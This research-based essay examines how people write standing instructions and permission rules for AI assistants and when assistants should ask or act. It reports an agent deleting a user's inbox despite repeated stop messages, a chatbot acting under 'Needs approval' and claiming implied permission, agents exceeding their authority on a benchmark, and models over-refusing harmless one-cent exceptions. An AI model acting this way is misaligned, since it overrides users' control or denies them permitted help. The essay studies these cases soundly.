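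These figures come from a model whose fatigue curve Turan chose, not from measurements of people. A reviewer whose reliability falls with every request will always do worse under a large enough load. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a human study to fit the curve. The percentages also depend on a scoring program that did badly on these deliberately hard actions. The model still usefully illustrates that a prompt about a harmless action uses up attention that a later prompt may need.

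Yan's experiment showed no sign of fatigue, though it was not designed to test for it. The session lasted about 11 minutes, and the people who saw the most prompts approved the least overreach. If fatigue had been the main influence, they should have approved the most. The rule-writers' permissiveness therefore needs another explanation, though fatigue might add to it over weeks of use.

Makers of coding agents already expect people to want fewer permission prompts. Yan notes that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an automatic mode in which a model makes some of the decisions. Anthropic presented it in 2026 as "a safer way to skip permissions". The company probably would not have built this mode unless many users found the prompts a burden, but we can't infer from this how carefully they read the prompts they do answer. A user who approves almost everything may be careless, or may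 have an agent that rarely proposes anything she would refuse.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists ways to tell these apart. One is to plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the person catches. Another is to check whether people disagree with the agent less over time or as its work becomes more complex. Less disagreement over time could mean that the agent has improved, so planted errors are the better test.

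### What an approval is worth

Participants in Yan's study often approved actions similar to ones they had said an assistant should never take. For example, a man might say beforehand that an assistant should never buy an optional extra he didn't ask for, then approve $12 of travel insurance. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" to a similar example later saw a prompt for the overreach action, and in 24 of those cases the person approved it.

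On one reading, the prompt brought out his real preference. "An optional add-on" could be anything, whereas $12 of insurance on a trip he is about to take is cheap and possibly useful. He now knew the price and the purpose, which he hadn't known when he gave his earlier answer, and he changed his mind for good reasons. The airport call supports this reading. It counts as overreach because no task required it, but at least 84% of people in every group approved it, and most travellers would probably be glad of it. Yan's measure of protection counts those approvals as failures. On this reading, the assistant should treat the on-the-spot decisions of the woman with the 8-to-6 rule as better evidence of her preferences than the rule itself.

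The other reading is that he acquiesced. The assistant had already chosen the insurance, "Allow" was one click away, and refusing would have meant thinking about it. This doesn't require fatigue, since a person can go along with the first request of the day.

The experiments count against the simplest version of the first reading, because something about the set-up changed people's answers. If approvals only revealed what people already wanted, randomly assigned groups should approve the same action about equally often. But 35% of the people asked to approve every action let the assistant read their private messages, compared with at least 17 of the 35 rule-writers (49%), even if everyone who had blocked it in advance is counted as refusing. The gap is larger when the airport call is excluded. Across the other six actions, people asked to approve everything said yes to 32% of prompts and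 rule-writers to 61%. Patil's two groups likewise differed by 41 points in how often they thought their rules had shared too much.

This doesn't show which group answered correctly. The people who approved every action may have been too suspicious, since a day of constant prompts can make an assistant seem untrustworthy. At the end of the day, Yan asked participants whether each action that had run was fine, not what they wanted, or something they were unsure about, but does not report their answers. Those answers would bear directly on which group was right, but they would still have the weakness found in Patil's study, because people who learn about an action afterwards tend to judge it more harshly than people who decide on it.

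Acquiescence affects yes and no answers unequally, and an assistant can use that difference. Suppose the woman's assistant proposes 100 actions and she wants 70 of them. She approves 68 of those 70 and refuses two by mistake. Of the other 30, she refuses 12 and approves 18 without much thought.

| | Actions she wants | Actions she doesn't want | Share she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| She approves | 68 | 18 | 79% |
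| She refuses | 2 | 12 | 14% |

Suppose an assistant asks a user to approve 100 actions, 70 of which she wants. If she approves an action, the chance that she wants it rises from 70% to only 79%, while a refusal lowers it to 14%. If she became so tired that she approved 28 of the 30 unwanted actions, an approval would raise the chance only to 71%, making it almost useless as evidence. In this example, a refusal is much better evidence of what she wants because refusing takes more effort than going along.

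An assistant also can't treat every later yes as a correction to a user's standing "never". The yes is a correction if she wrote the rule only because no exception came to mind, but not if she meant it as a precommitment. Only 16 of Yan's 140 rules contained the word "never", and the reasons for them are unknown. Asking her when she writes the rule whether it should hold even against her own later requests would settle this, and one short question takes far less time than asking about every action.

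## Whether language models can close the gap

The woman with the 8-to-6 rule can now tell her AI assistant, "Colleagues can see where I am during working hours, unless I'm somewhere private." The location apps of 2010 had no setting for "somewhere private", but a language model can apply the instruction by finding the scan in her calendar and judging whether a hospital counts as private.

This should remove many errors of expression. A model told "email me on days when I get to work by nine" would be unlikely to take it to mean exactly nine, but half of Huang and Cakmak's participants wrote a rule that meant that. Errors of foresight are harder to remove. If the woman had written only "from 8 to 6", a model would have to notice that she hadn't thought of hospitals, and then judge whether it may depart from what she wrote.

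### Rules that settle the case

When an instruction settles a case, current models nearly always follow it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave three models written policies and cases in which the policy determined whether to go ahead or check with the user. The models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their scores on the two kinds of case, was between 97.3% and 100%. A model that always asked would get 50%. All six errors were unnecessary questions, asked when a case mentioned a legal hold or a review that the policy did not make relevant. The models also chose correctly at all 17 decision points adapted from a benchmark of retail tasks.

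This skill doesn't help the woman at the hospital if her instruction is still "from 8 to 6".

### Actions the instruction doesn't mention

DelegationBench has 156 short scenarios, most of which no written policy settles. Each has an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer-science students judged the same scenarios, and Pochampally compared their answers with those of ten models.

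In 12 pairs of scenarios, only the instruction changes. For example, the user asks the assistant to move a meeting to 3 p.m. in one version, and in the other asks it to review tomorrow's calendar for conflicts and report what it finds. When the instruction no longer asked for the action, the models' rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. The students' share of "act" votes fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%, or from 29 of 36 votes to 19. A majority of them would still have acted in 8 of the 12 cases, though at least five of those majorities must have been two to one.

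The models almost never did what the user hadn't asked for, while the students were divided. Three students are too few to show what most users want, but their disagreement is a good reason for an assistant to ask. In *DelegationBench*, asking before moving the meeting has little downside for a strict model, though the downside would be greater if it had to ask fifty times a day.

Other features affected the models less consistently. Making an action irreversible lowered their rate of acting by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference to most models, although a rule about location is almost entirely about that. These figures are rough because each feature was tested on only three families of scenarios, and 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else.

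Software practitioners seem to weigh several of these things at once. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey, found that their permission decisions depended on the action's scope and risk, the task and the environment. They also cared whether an action matched what they had wanted and whether they could undo it. The study recommends that permission systems separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user asked for. For example, the woman's assistant may have standing permission to edit her calendar, even though today she has asked only for a list of clashes.

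### Judging and acting

Pochampally also turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often during the tasks than it had chosen to when judging the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but in 4.2% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.6 Flash went from 40.0% to 6.7%.

One explanation is that a model free to choose its action picks a milder one that needs no permission, such as moving a file to the trash instead of deleting it permanently. This can explain only part of the drop, because 60% to 84% of the tasks, depending on the model, ended with the model using the same tool that the judging version had proposed. Two reviewers thought that about 95% of those calls did what the scenario intended. The tasks also differed from the judgments in that they never mentioned permission and required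 a different form of answer, and the experiment can't separate these causes. Still, a person who tests her assistant by asking what it would do about a hospital visit may get an answer more cautious than what it actually does.

A model's judgments also depend on how a question is presented. Presenting the same decision in five equivalent ways changed one model's rate of acting by up to 52.5 percentage points, but the steadiest model's by only 4.2. When asked the same question five times in the same way, the models gave the same answer every time in 53% to 94% of scenarios. Models therefore apply a written rule somewhat inconsistently when they have to interpret it.

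Much of this doesn't show up in the agreement rate. The ten models matched the students' majority answer in 51% to 73% of scenarios. After looking at the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a crude rule to ask for permission if certain risky words appear. It matched the students 69% of the time, better than eight of the ten models. But its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs, while the models' rates of acting moved in the expected direction in 46% to 71% of them. The keyword rule, like "never allow" in the location example, scores well without responding to what matters.

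Having a model ask the user also has difficulties. When a model ended a task with a question, Pochampally replied, "Yes, go ahead with that action." The model then acted 97.5% of the time if it had simply asked for permission, but only a third of the time if it had asked about timing, since "yes" doesn't answer "now or tomorrow morning?" A rule that tells the assistant to ask therefore works best when the assistant asks something a busy person can answer in one word.

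### One cent over the limit

Suppose a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and to pay no more than $10. The shop charges $10.01. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, found that 92.3% of people would buy the flour, but most of the language models they tested would not.

The experiment had ten scenarios, each with a simple policy and six degrees of violation, and 303 people in the United States answered one version of each. People's answers depended on the size of the violation. When an address was 15 miles outside a company's delivery area, 90.6% refused the delivery, but when it was a hundredth of a mile outside, 59.6% approved it. The 13 models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, mostly refused at every level. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and level, and Google's, the most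 flexible, did so in 48.

Telling a model to reason as a virtue ethicist or a consequentialist barely helped. GPT-4o still refused to buy the flour, saying that going a cent over the limit might upset the friend or show a lack of integrity. Having GPT-4o mini reason step by step reduced the average difference between its refusal rate and people's from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

Further training on people's answers, known as fine-tuning, worked much better. The researchers tried it with bare yes-or-no answers and with people's written explanations, for example that the shop should pay for a shirt that arrived torn.

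| Average distance from people's refusal rate (points) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Fine-tuned on yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Fine-tuned on explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Fine-tuned on explanations from a different scenario | 23.6 | 15.8 |

DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn how people decide as well as what they decide. The GPT-4o results support this, especially since that model got only 50 explanations per scenario but 303 yes-or-no answers. With Gemini, however, the yes-or-no answers alone worked slightly better. The last row is more encouraging, because a model that had seen people's reasons in one situation moved closer to people's decisions in situations it hadn't been trained on. The researchers ruled out that it had merely learned to refuse less.

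The distance measure needs care because it compares one model with a crowd. About 60% of people approved the delivery a hundredth of a mile out, so a model that always approves is 40 points from the human rate, and one that always refuses is 60 points away. A model that approved at random 60% of the time would match people almost perfectly, but customers would get different answers to the same request. Some of the distance that remains after fine-tuning may come from a model being more consistent than 303 people with different views.

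The study also did not ask people who had set a $10 limit whether they would want the flour at $10.01. Most presumably would, but the participants imagined themselves as the shopper, so they were guessing what the friend would want. Participants and models also had to answer yes or no, when the natural thing to do in the shop is to phone the friend. GPT-4o did suggest telling the friend about the price. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may handle the flour case better.

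In the examples above, following the policy strictly means refusing something. At the hospital it would mean sharing, and an exception would narrow the woman's rule, which is the smaller step on Schauer's account. We can't tell from the experiment whether models make exceptions of that sort more readily.

### Whether models understand what a rule is for

In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) tested whether the models refuse because they can't consider anything beyond a rule's wording. They used the kind of story found in the human studies of wording and purpose, such as the restaurant that bans dogs to prevent disturbances. Models might have memorised the published stories, so the researchers wrote new ones after the first four models' training data ended. In the new version, a squawking parrot defeats the rule's purpose without violating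 its wording.

Both the wording and the purpose affected the verdicts of all four models and of 115 people. On the published stories, every model gave the wording more weight than people did. People relied on it slightly less in the new stories, which the researchers hadn't predicted, and so did the models. For a later set of smaller models, the correlation between a model's average verdicts and people's was typically about .91, and never below .77, even when the researchers reworded the instructions or reversed the answer scale.

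These models evidently take a rule's purpose into account, yet others refused to buy the flour. The difference may come from the questions used. "Did he break the rule?" is only about the rule, so a person can answer yes and still think the guide dog should come in. "Do you buy the flour?" calls for a decision for someone else, and a model may recognise that an exception is harmless without making it on the friend's behalf. The friend's price limit also comes without a reason, unlike the ban on dogs. Because the studies also used different models, this explanation is plausible but untested.

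More reasoning doesn't reliably change how much weight models give to purpose. It increased that weight in GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5, but Nunes and colleagues found no detectable change in most of the other reasoning models.

### Getting the rule out of the person

A model can also help before there is any rule to apply. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), a model questions a person to find out what she wants. The tasks include learning which articles she would like to read, which email addresses she thinks a form should accept, and when she would consider it ethical to steal a loaf of bread. In one version, the model makes up cases for her to judge, such as a particular email address. It is instructed not to assume that any answer is complete and to keep probing.

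This could prevent errors of foresight. The woman didn't think of a hospital on the Sunday, but a model trained on thousands of stories about awkward disclosures could easily ask about one. But its questions may shape the answers, as the order of cases did for the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested.

People's criteria change as they judge cases. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who build products with language models use a tool for checking a model's output. The model's task was to pull the names of people, companies and other entities out of 100 tweets. Participants chose criteria, such as "every entity is a proper noun", and graded outputs as good or bad. The tool then looked for automatic checks that matched their grades.

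The researchers call this *criteria drift*. People needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered their criteria by grading. Some added a criterion when they met a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they thought was fine, to be consistent with earlier grades.

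Some of these changes are more welcome than others. Adding a criterion after seeing a new mistake covers something the participants had failed to foresee. They may have relaxed "every" to "most" because the original rule was too strict, or because they had got used to what the model produced. A grade given for consistency's sake just follows a rule, so it can't be used to check that rule.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, looked for drift in two other fields, nutrition and mathematics teaching. Experts, lay users and five models wrote criteria for a model's output after reading only the request, then again after seeing the output. The researchers confirmed that criteria drifted between the two stages, and found that everyone's criteria became more alike in the second because people and models based them on the output they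 had seen. Experts often thought of their most distinctive criteria, such as avoiding lasting misconceptions, before seeing any output.

Looking at cases first can therefore make a rule too narrow. A woman who bases her location rule on last week's requests will cover those requests but may miss a concern that none of them raised. If she wrote the rule first and then revised it against cases, she would draw on both her general concerns and her judgments about the cases.

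Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, compared three ways of turning a person's preferences into a working filter. Thirty-seven non-programmers each labelled 100 comments from political YouTube videos as ones they would keep or remove. They then had 15 minutes to build a filter with each method, in random order: labelling examples, writing keyword-based rules, and describing what they wanted to a language model. The researchers scored each filter against the person's own 100 labels, which directly tested stated rules against case judgments.

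Describing the filter to a model generally worked best and fastest. Those filters reduced over-permitting by catching more of the comments people wanted removed, and about the same share of their removals were correct. But the gains often stopped within the first five minutes. People then tried pasting in comments the filter had got wrong, or writing prompts that looked like keyword rules, and struggled to make steady progress.

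Participants found prose easiest for describing preferences that were general and fairly clear to them. They found keyword rules easier for a specific topic or event, and they preferred labelling when they knew an unwanted comment on sight but couldn't say why. The experiment may also overstate how well all of the methods work, because participants had judged 100 comments before they wrote anything, practice the woman didn't have when she wrote her rule.

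### From one decision to a rule

An assistant can also turn a person's decision in one case into a broader rule. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) is a system for comparing ways to involve users in an AI agent's permissions, and one of its six assistants works this way. Yan reports that in tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case might not fit a later one. No design was best in every setting. User input improved privacy and security overall, though real users might answer less carefully than simulated ones.

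A single decision is a poor basis for a rule because many rules fit it. On the evening of the delayed train, the woman let a colleague see where she was. Five facts might have mattered: he was a colleague, he was about to meet her, she was travelling, it was evening, and it was a weekday. A rule can require or ignore each fact, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible rules, from "always share" to "share only when all five hold", and all of them fit her decision.

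The two requests have only two facts in common, the colleague and the weekday, so her refusal at the hospital eliminates only the four rules that require nothing beyond those facts. That leaves 28. Asking about a near miss would eliminate more. Would she have shared with a colleague on the same train on the same evening if he had not been about to meet her? A no would eliminate the 16 rules that ignore the meeting, and a yes would eliminate the 16 that require it. Five such questions, one for each fact, would identify her rule.

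This assumes that her preference is a fixed list of required facts, which Dancy would deny, and that she answers reliably. It still shows why the choice of cases matters. Her past requests will seldom include two that differ in just one respect, but a model can make up such a pair, as in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*.

Another approach is to predict a person's decisions without relying on a stated rule. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people whether an assistant should share particular data, such as a passport number, in a range of imagined tasks. Their system combines a language model that sees examples of the person's past decisions with *collaborative filtering*, which predicts a person's choices from those of people who have answered similarly. It was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% on the predictions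 it was most confident about.

The other reported figures allow a fairer assessment. Precision was 92.8%, which I take to mean that people wanted 92.8% of the sharing that the system allowed, and recall was 85.2%, the share of wanted sharing that it allowed. If people wanted to share in a fraction *p* of cases, the system over-blocked 0.148*p* and over-permitted 0.066*p*. Together these make up its 14.9% of errors, so

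0.148*p* + 0.066*p* = 0.149, and *p* is about 0.70.

The system therefore wrongly allowed sharing in about 5 cases in 100 and wrongly blocked it in about 10. It was right 85.1% of the time, compared with about 70% for the rule "always share". Without any history of the person's decisions, however, it was right only 66.9% of the time, no better than that rule. Decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised accuracy by 10.8%. By the weighted measure used for the location rules, the system does better than "never share" unless a wrong disclosure is more than about 13 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

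Learning from similar people could help at the hospital, where PeopleFinder's nearest-neighbour method would fail. People who answer as a user does tend to keep medical visits private, and collaborative filtering can use this even if she has never faced the question. The prediction will be worst for someone with unusual wishes, who most needs to state a rule. Wu and colleagues also learned only from imagined tasks, and people often gave permissions that were too broad or too narrow.

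### Ambiguities nobody noticed

A model has to settle questions that the principal left open, whether it applies a written instruction or infers one from decisions. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that when a term has several legitimate readings, a model's silently picking one is a harm in itself. They cite an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" under a 2023 law. Instead of reviewing each book, the district had ChatGPT screen the catalogue, so ChatGPT's reading of the phrase helped determine what pupils could borrow.

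"Somewhere private" is open to interpretation in the same way. It could mean a place that is closed to the public, such as a client's office, or a place the woman would rather not be seen, such as a hospital. Even on the second reading, a lunch with a recruiter might or might not count. A model will decide whether it does, and she may never learn that the case was unclear. A colleague may mention it if the model shares too much, but she will probably hear nothing if it shares too little.

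Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models differ from people who interpret for others. One system can impose the same reading on many users, people tend to take its answer as final, and it offers no recognised way to appeal. They also worry that people lose the occasion to think. Before law-school rankings dominated, they note, applicants had to work out for themselves what made a school good, which a ranking lets them skip. This worry is strongest if people construct preferences when asked. The woman may have had no view about the recruiter until a request arrived, in which case the model's choice replaces a decision she would have made and can't be judged as a correct or incorrect prediction.

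As a general objection, this is too broad. Nobody can apply an instruction without interpreting it, and a secretary who checked every possible meaning of "private" could not do the job. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model must often choose one reading to be useful, and they object only where the choice does harm. For a standing instruction, that means cases where the readings lead to different actions and the principal would mind which one the assistant took.

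This happened in Shankar's study, where every participant had a criterion that outputs should contain no hashtags. One participant meant that the model should ignore any name that appeared as a hashtag, so "#Nike" would yield nothing. Another meant only that it should drop the symbol and keep "Nike". The tool gave both of them the same check, which looked for the "#" character. This check was wrong for the first participant, and further grading could not fix it because every candidate check used the same reading of the criterion, the one the second participant intended. Some participants in this position were puzzled that their grades seemed to make no difference.

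One remedy is to show people how a model has interpreted their rule before it takes effect. In *AC4A* (2026), a user can write "grant access to calendar for July to see my schedule", and a model turns the sentence into a formal permission that the user reviews and can change. The woman would then see whether her assistant had taken "private" to include the client's office. But she would have to read the formal version carefully, and people are often wrong about what such rules will do. Permissions can also overlap, so deleting one may leave the same access open through another, and *AC4A* relies on the user to notice this.

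## Writing standing instructions for an AI assistant

The woman with the 8-to-6 rule now wants her assistant to handle her email and buy small things for the house. Assistants take standing instructions in several forms, and the software enforces only some of them, so she has to decide where to put each instruction as well as what it should say.

### Prose, permission rules and model review

The simplest standing instructions are prose in a file that the assistant reads at the start of every session. Claude Code reads a CLAUDE.md file that the user writes, along with the model's own notes from earlier corrections. Anthropic's documentation describes both as "context, not enforced configuration". It recommends files under 200 lines and wording concrete enough to check, such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly". If two instructions conflict, the model may pick one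 arbitrarily.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their own email and other services, also reads its instructions from files. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* offers a template in which each order states what the agent may do, when it should act, what needs the owner's approval, and when it should stop and ask for help. In one example, the owner reviews every social media post for the first 30 days, then gives standing approval.

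Permission rules work differently, because a program checks them before an action runs. In Claude Code, a rule can allow an action, deny it or require the user's approval, and Anthropic states that these rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule. Schauer finds that decisions under American law involve a brief look for special reasons to set a rule aside, but the program makes no such check.

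In the third form, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Claude Code now starts this way by default in terminal sessions, although Anthropic warns that this "auto mode" does not guarantee safety. An explicit ask rule still produces a prompt, because the software checks such rules before the reviewing model sees the action. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer that the operating system enforces. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that can approve requests to act outside the sandbox without changing its limits.

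Products for the general public give users less control. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that most relied on frequent prompts. The usual alternative was review by a model that users could barely see or adjust. In the Claude chatbot, a user could set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", Claude still created an email draft without asking, and when the researchers asked why, it replied that their request had implied permission. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for the remote browser it works in. These details may have changed since, but the woman shouldn't assume that "Needs approval" means she will see every action first.

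### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". In her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent started deleting messages. She wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

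The same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it filled the model's context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. The software then compressed the earlier conversation to make room, and the instruction was lost. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent said afterwards that it would add her request as a permanent rule.

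Yue's instruction said what she meant and covered the case, and she hadn't changed her mind. A permanent rule in a file would survive the compression, but the model would still have to read it and act on it. If the agent had had access to the mailbox without permission to delete, the emails would have been safe whatever the model had lost. Yue's messages telling it to stop may have failed for a similar reason. Readers told her that OpenClaw's software recognises a plain "stop" as a command, in which case her longer messages probably reached the model as ordinary text.

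This is one person's account, but there is wider evidence that agents exceed their instructions. Pochampally cites a benchmark built from 44 real cases of agents acting beyond their authority. On that benchmark, four models exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs.

### A first instruction and 20 past cases

The woman's first instruction reads:

> Delete promotional email. Accept meeting invitations if I'm free. Reorder groceries and household supplies when they run low, up to $30 an order. Leave everything else to me.

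To check it, she takes 20 cases from the past month, made up of 12 emails and 8 things she bought or thought about buying. She picks them at random, because the ones she remembers best will be unusual. For each case she notes what she would want the assistant to do, and only then works out what the instruction would make it do, since seeing a rule's answer first can affect what people say they want. The two agree in 15 cases. These are the other five:

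| Past case | What the instruction does | What she wants | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| An airline's advert that also gives a new departure time for her flight | Deletes it | Keep it | Change the rule: archive, don't delete |
| An invitation to a sales presentation from a stranger | Accepts it | Leave it | Change the rule: only people at her company |
| A $26 grocery order the day before a holiday | Places it | Don't order | Add an exception for when she is away |
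| A $34 pack of dishwasher tablets | Leaves it to her | Buy it | Keep the rule |
| A $22 set of wine glasses in a one-day sale | Leaves it to her | Buy it | Keep the rule |

She has the assistant archive everything because she could never finish a list of senders whose mail it must not delete. If it misjudges a message like the airline's, she has to search for it but doesn't miss a flight. The grocery rule is right on nearly every day of the year, so she keeps it and adds an exception that the assistant can check against her calendar.

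She keeps the rule in the last two cases for different reasons. She no longer trusts her verdict on the wine glasses, which she bought at eleven at night because the sale ended at midnight, and which are still in their box. She would still buy the tablets, but ordering them herself takes a minute. The revised instruction reads:

> Archive promotional email and never delete anything. Accept invitations from people at my company if I'm free. Reorder groceries and household supplies when they run low, up to $30 an order, but nothing that would arrive while I'm away. Leave everything else to me.

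Without the wine glasses, her first instruction was wrong in 4 of 20 cases, or 20%, though the true error rate could easily be anywhere between about 6% and 44%. The revised instruction gets only the tablets wrong, but she wrote it to fit these cases, so it needs testing on another 20 next month. She should expect a smaller improvement on those, since revision fixed only a minority of the mismatches in PeopleFinder.

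A random sample will also often miss rare cases. If one message in 50 is of some awkward kind, there is about a two in three chance (0.98²⁰) that a sample of 20 contains none. She can ask a language model to invent some unusual cases and judge those herself as well. This kind of check still can't find problems like the one that didn't show up in Yue's test inbox, since 20 cases at a time would never have filled the context window.

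### One mismatch, three answers

The three views give different advice about the dishwasher tablets. If case judgments show what she wants, the assistant should buy them. She wrote "$30" because she doesn't want surprises on her card, and a pack she buys every other month isn't a surprise. The assistant should treat her judgment about the tablets as better evidence than her written rule, and buy the next $34 pack too.

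A defender of written rules would say the assistant should leave the order to her. The limit is useful because she doesn't have to check charges below it, and she knows the assistant didn't make any above it. If the assistant goes over the limit today because it has a good reason to spend $34, it will have a good reason to spend $38 next month.

On the third view, she should ask whether she would rather give up the limit or the verdict, and then test the result on other cases. If she raised the limit to $35, for example, the assistant would buy the $33 cleaning gadget that she was glad to leave alone in one of the 20 cases. She could write "up to $30, or $40 for something I've bought before", which fits both cases, but the longer rule would save her only a minute every other month.

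Here the defender of the written rule gives the best advice, because the mismatch between rule and judgment causes her so little trouble. The views differ less on the groceries. A defender of rules has no reason to object when the assistant applies a holiday exception written in advance, because that exception is part of the rule.

### Which parts the software should enforce

"Never delete anything" and "$30 an order" are exact, and breaking them could do serious damage, so the woman should have software enforce them where her assistant allows it. "Promotional", "run low" and "while I'm away" need interpretation, so they have to stay in prose.

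The two exact limits call for different kinds of rule. A deny rule suits deletion, since archiving does nearly everything she wants deletion to do. An ask rule suits purchases above $30, because it lets her approve the tablets when she wants the assistant to buy them. A deny rule would block that purchase too, and if her assistant works like Claude Code, an allow rule for tablets could not override it.

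Enforced rules still have the gaps that Schauer found in all generalisations. Anthropic warns that a rule blocking commands that begin with "git push", which uploads code, does not stop the same command written another way. Similarly, a block on deleting email might not stop an assistant from marking messages as spam, even if the mail program deletes everything in the spam folder every month.

Software may also need a model to determine which actions a rule covers. Yan built a program in which a model sorts an agent's tools into categories, such as spending and deleting, and software then applies the user's rules. She simulated a "never" rule for each category on 120 tools, many of them ambiguous or high-stakes. The program let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the rest. When it sent doubtful tools to the user instead, the first error rate fell to 11%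 and the second rose to 7%. Yan concludes that the sorting is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself.

### When a question is worth asking

An ask rule costs the woman time whenever it applies, and her answers can be wrong too. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the instruction is wrong, *e*′ the share in which her on-the-spot decision is wrong, *L* the loss from a mistake, and *c* the cost of interrupting her. Following the instruction costs *e* × *L* on average, and asking costs *c* + *e*′ × *L*. The assistant should ask when

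*e* × *L* > *c* + *e*′ × *L*.

Suppose the instruction is wrong 20% of the time, as in her audit, and her answers to prompts are wrong 10% of the time. An interruption takes a minute, which she values at $0.50. A wrongly deleted message costs her $20 on average, because some matter a great deal, while a wrongly archived one costs $2 in search time.

| | Deleting a message (*L* = $20) | Archiving a message (*L* = $2) |
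|---|---|---|
| Follow the instruction | $4.00 | $0.40 |
| Ask her | $0.50 + $2.00 = $2.50 | $0.50 + $0.20 = $0.70 |

The assistant should ask before deleting a message but not before archiving one. Archiving without asking costs an average of $0.40 per message, compared with $2.50 for asking and then deleting, so making the action reversible helps the user more than asking does.

Asking is worthwhile when *L* is greater than *c*/(*e* − *e*′), which is $5 here. The threshold rises to $25 if revising the instruction cuts its error rate to 12%, or if the instruction stays the same but frequent prompts tire her so much that 18% of her answers are wrong. If her answers are wrong as often as the instruction, no loss is large enough to make asking worthwhile.

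The average error rate can hide cases where the assistant should ask first. Suppose a wrong purchase costs her $4 in returns and trouble. The instruction is wrong for 10% of orders from shops she knows and 50% of orders from new ones. A quarter of her orders go to new shops, so it is still wrong 20% of the time overall. Never asking costs $0.80 an order and always asking costs $0.90. Asking only about new shops costs about $0.53, so "Ask me before ordering from a shop I haven't used" is better than either blanket rule.

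Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, described this kind of reasoning in his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His example was LookOut, a program that read an email the user had opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to add a meeting to their calendar. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in between, and went ahead if it was high. Suppose that acting when the user doesn't want it and failing to act when they do would each cost them $5, and that they always answer questions correctly. Asking a question that costs $0.50 is then worthwhile if the probability that they want the action is between 10% and 90%.

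Horvitz's method needs a probability for each case, whereas the audit gives only an average. A model can estimate that probability, but the estimate may be badly off in the unusual cases where she most needs it. LookOut also tried to time its offers for when the user had probably finished reading the message. The same question disrupts her less at the end of her morning email than in a meeting, so an assistant could save up the questions that can wait.

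### What people have tested

Researchers have tested having people review what their rules did, mostly for location sharing. This helped in PeopleFinder and Locaccino, but many mismatches between rules and judgments remained. OpenClaw similarly advises users to read the agent's logs every week, which seems likely to work about as well, though OpenClaw reports no test.

Some evidence also supports looking at cases before writing a rule. Doing so made blanket statements rarer in the AutoTap survey and absolute answers rarer in Baron and Leshner's experiments. But it doesn't necessarily make people commit themselves. Yan's rule-writers judged examples first and still mostly chose "ask".

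The evidence on giving a model examples is mixed. A few past decisions improved predictions in Wu and colleagues' study, but pasting in misjudged comments did little for Wang's participants. DiSorbo and colleagues had some success training models on people's explanations. The woman can't retrain her assistant, but she could add a reason to her instruction, such as "up to $30, because I don't want surprises on my card". It's reasonable to guess from their result that this would help, but they didn't test it.

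Other advice is only a proposal so far. Anthropic recommends concrete wording and OpenClaw recommends starting with narrow authority, but neither recommendation comes with published tests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that agents could take tentative actions before getting approval and undo them if the user refuses. That would work for archiving a message but not for sending one.

*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that systems distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach and not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. If the woman refuses a $12 order of soap, she may dislike the soap, the shop or the idea of the assistant buying soap at all. Claude Code already lets a user attach a comment to a refusal, and the model receives it as the reason, so she could say which it was.

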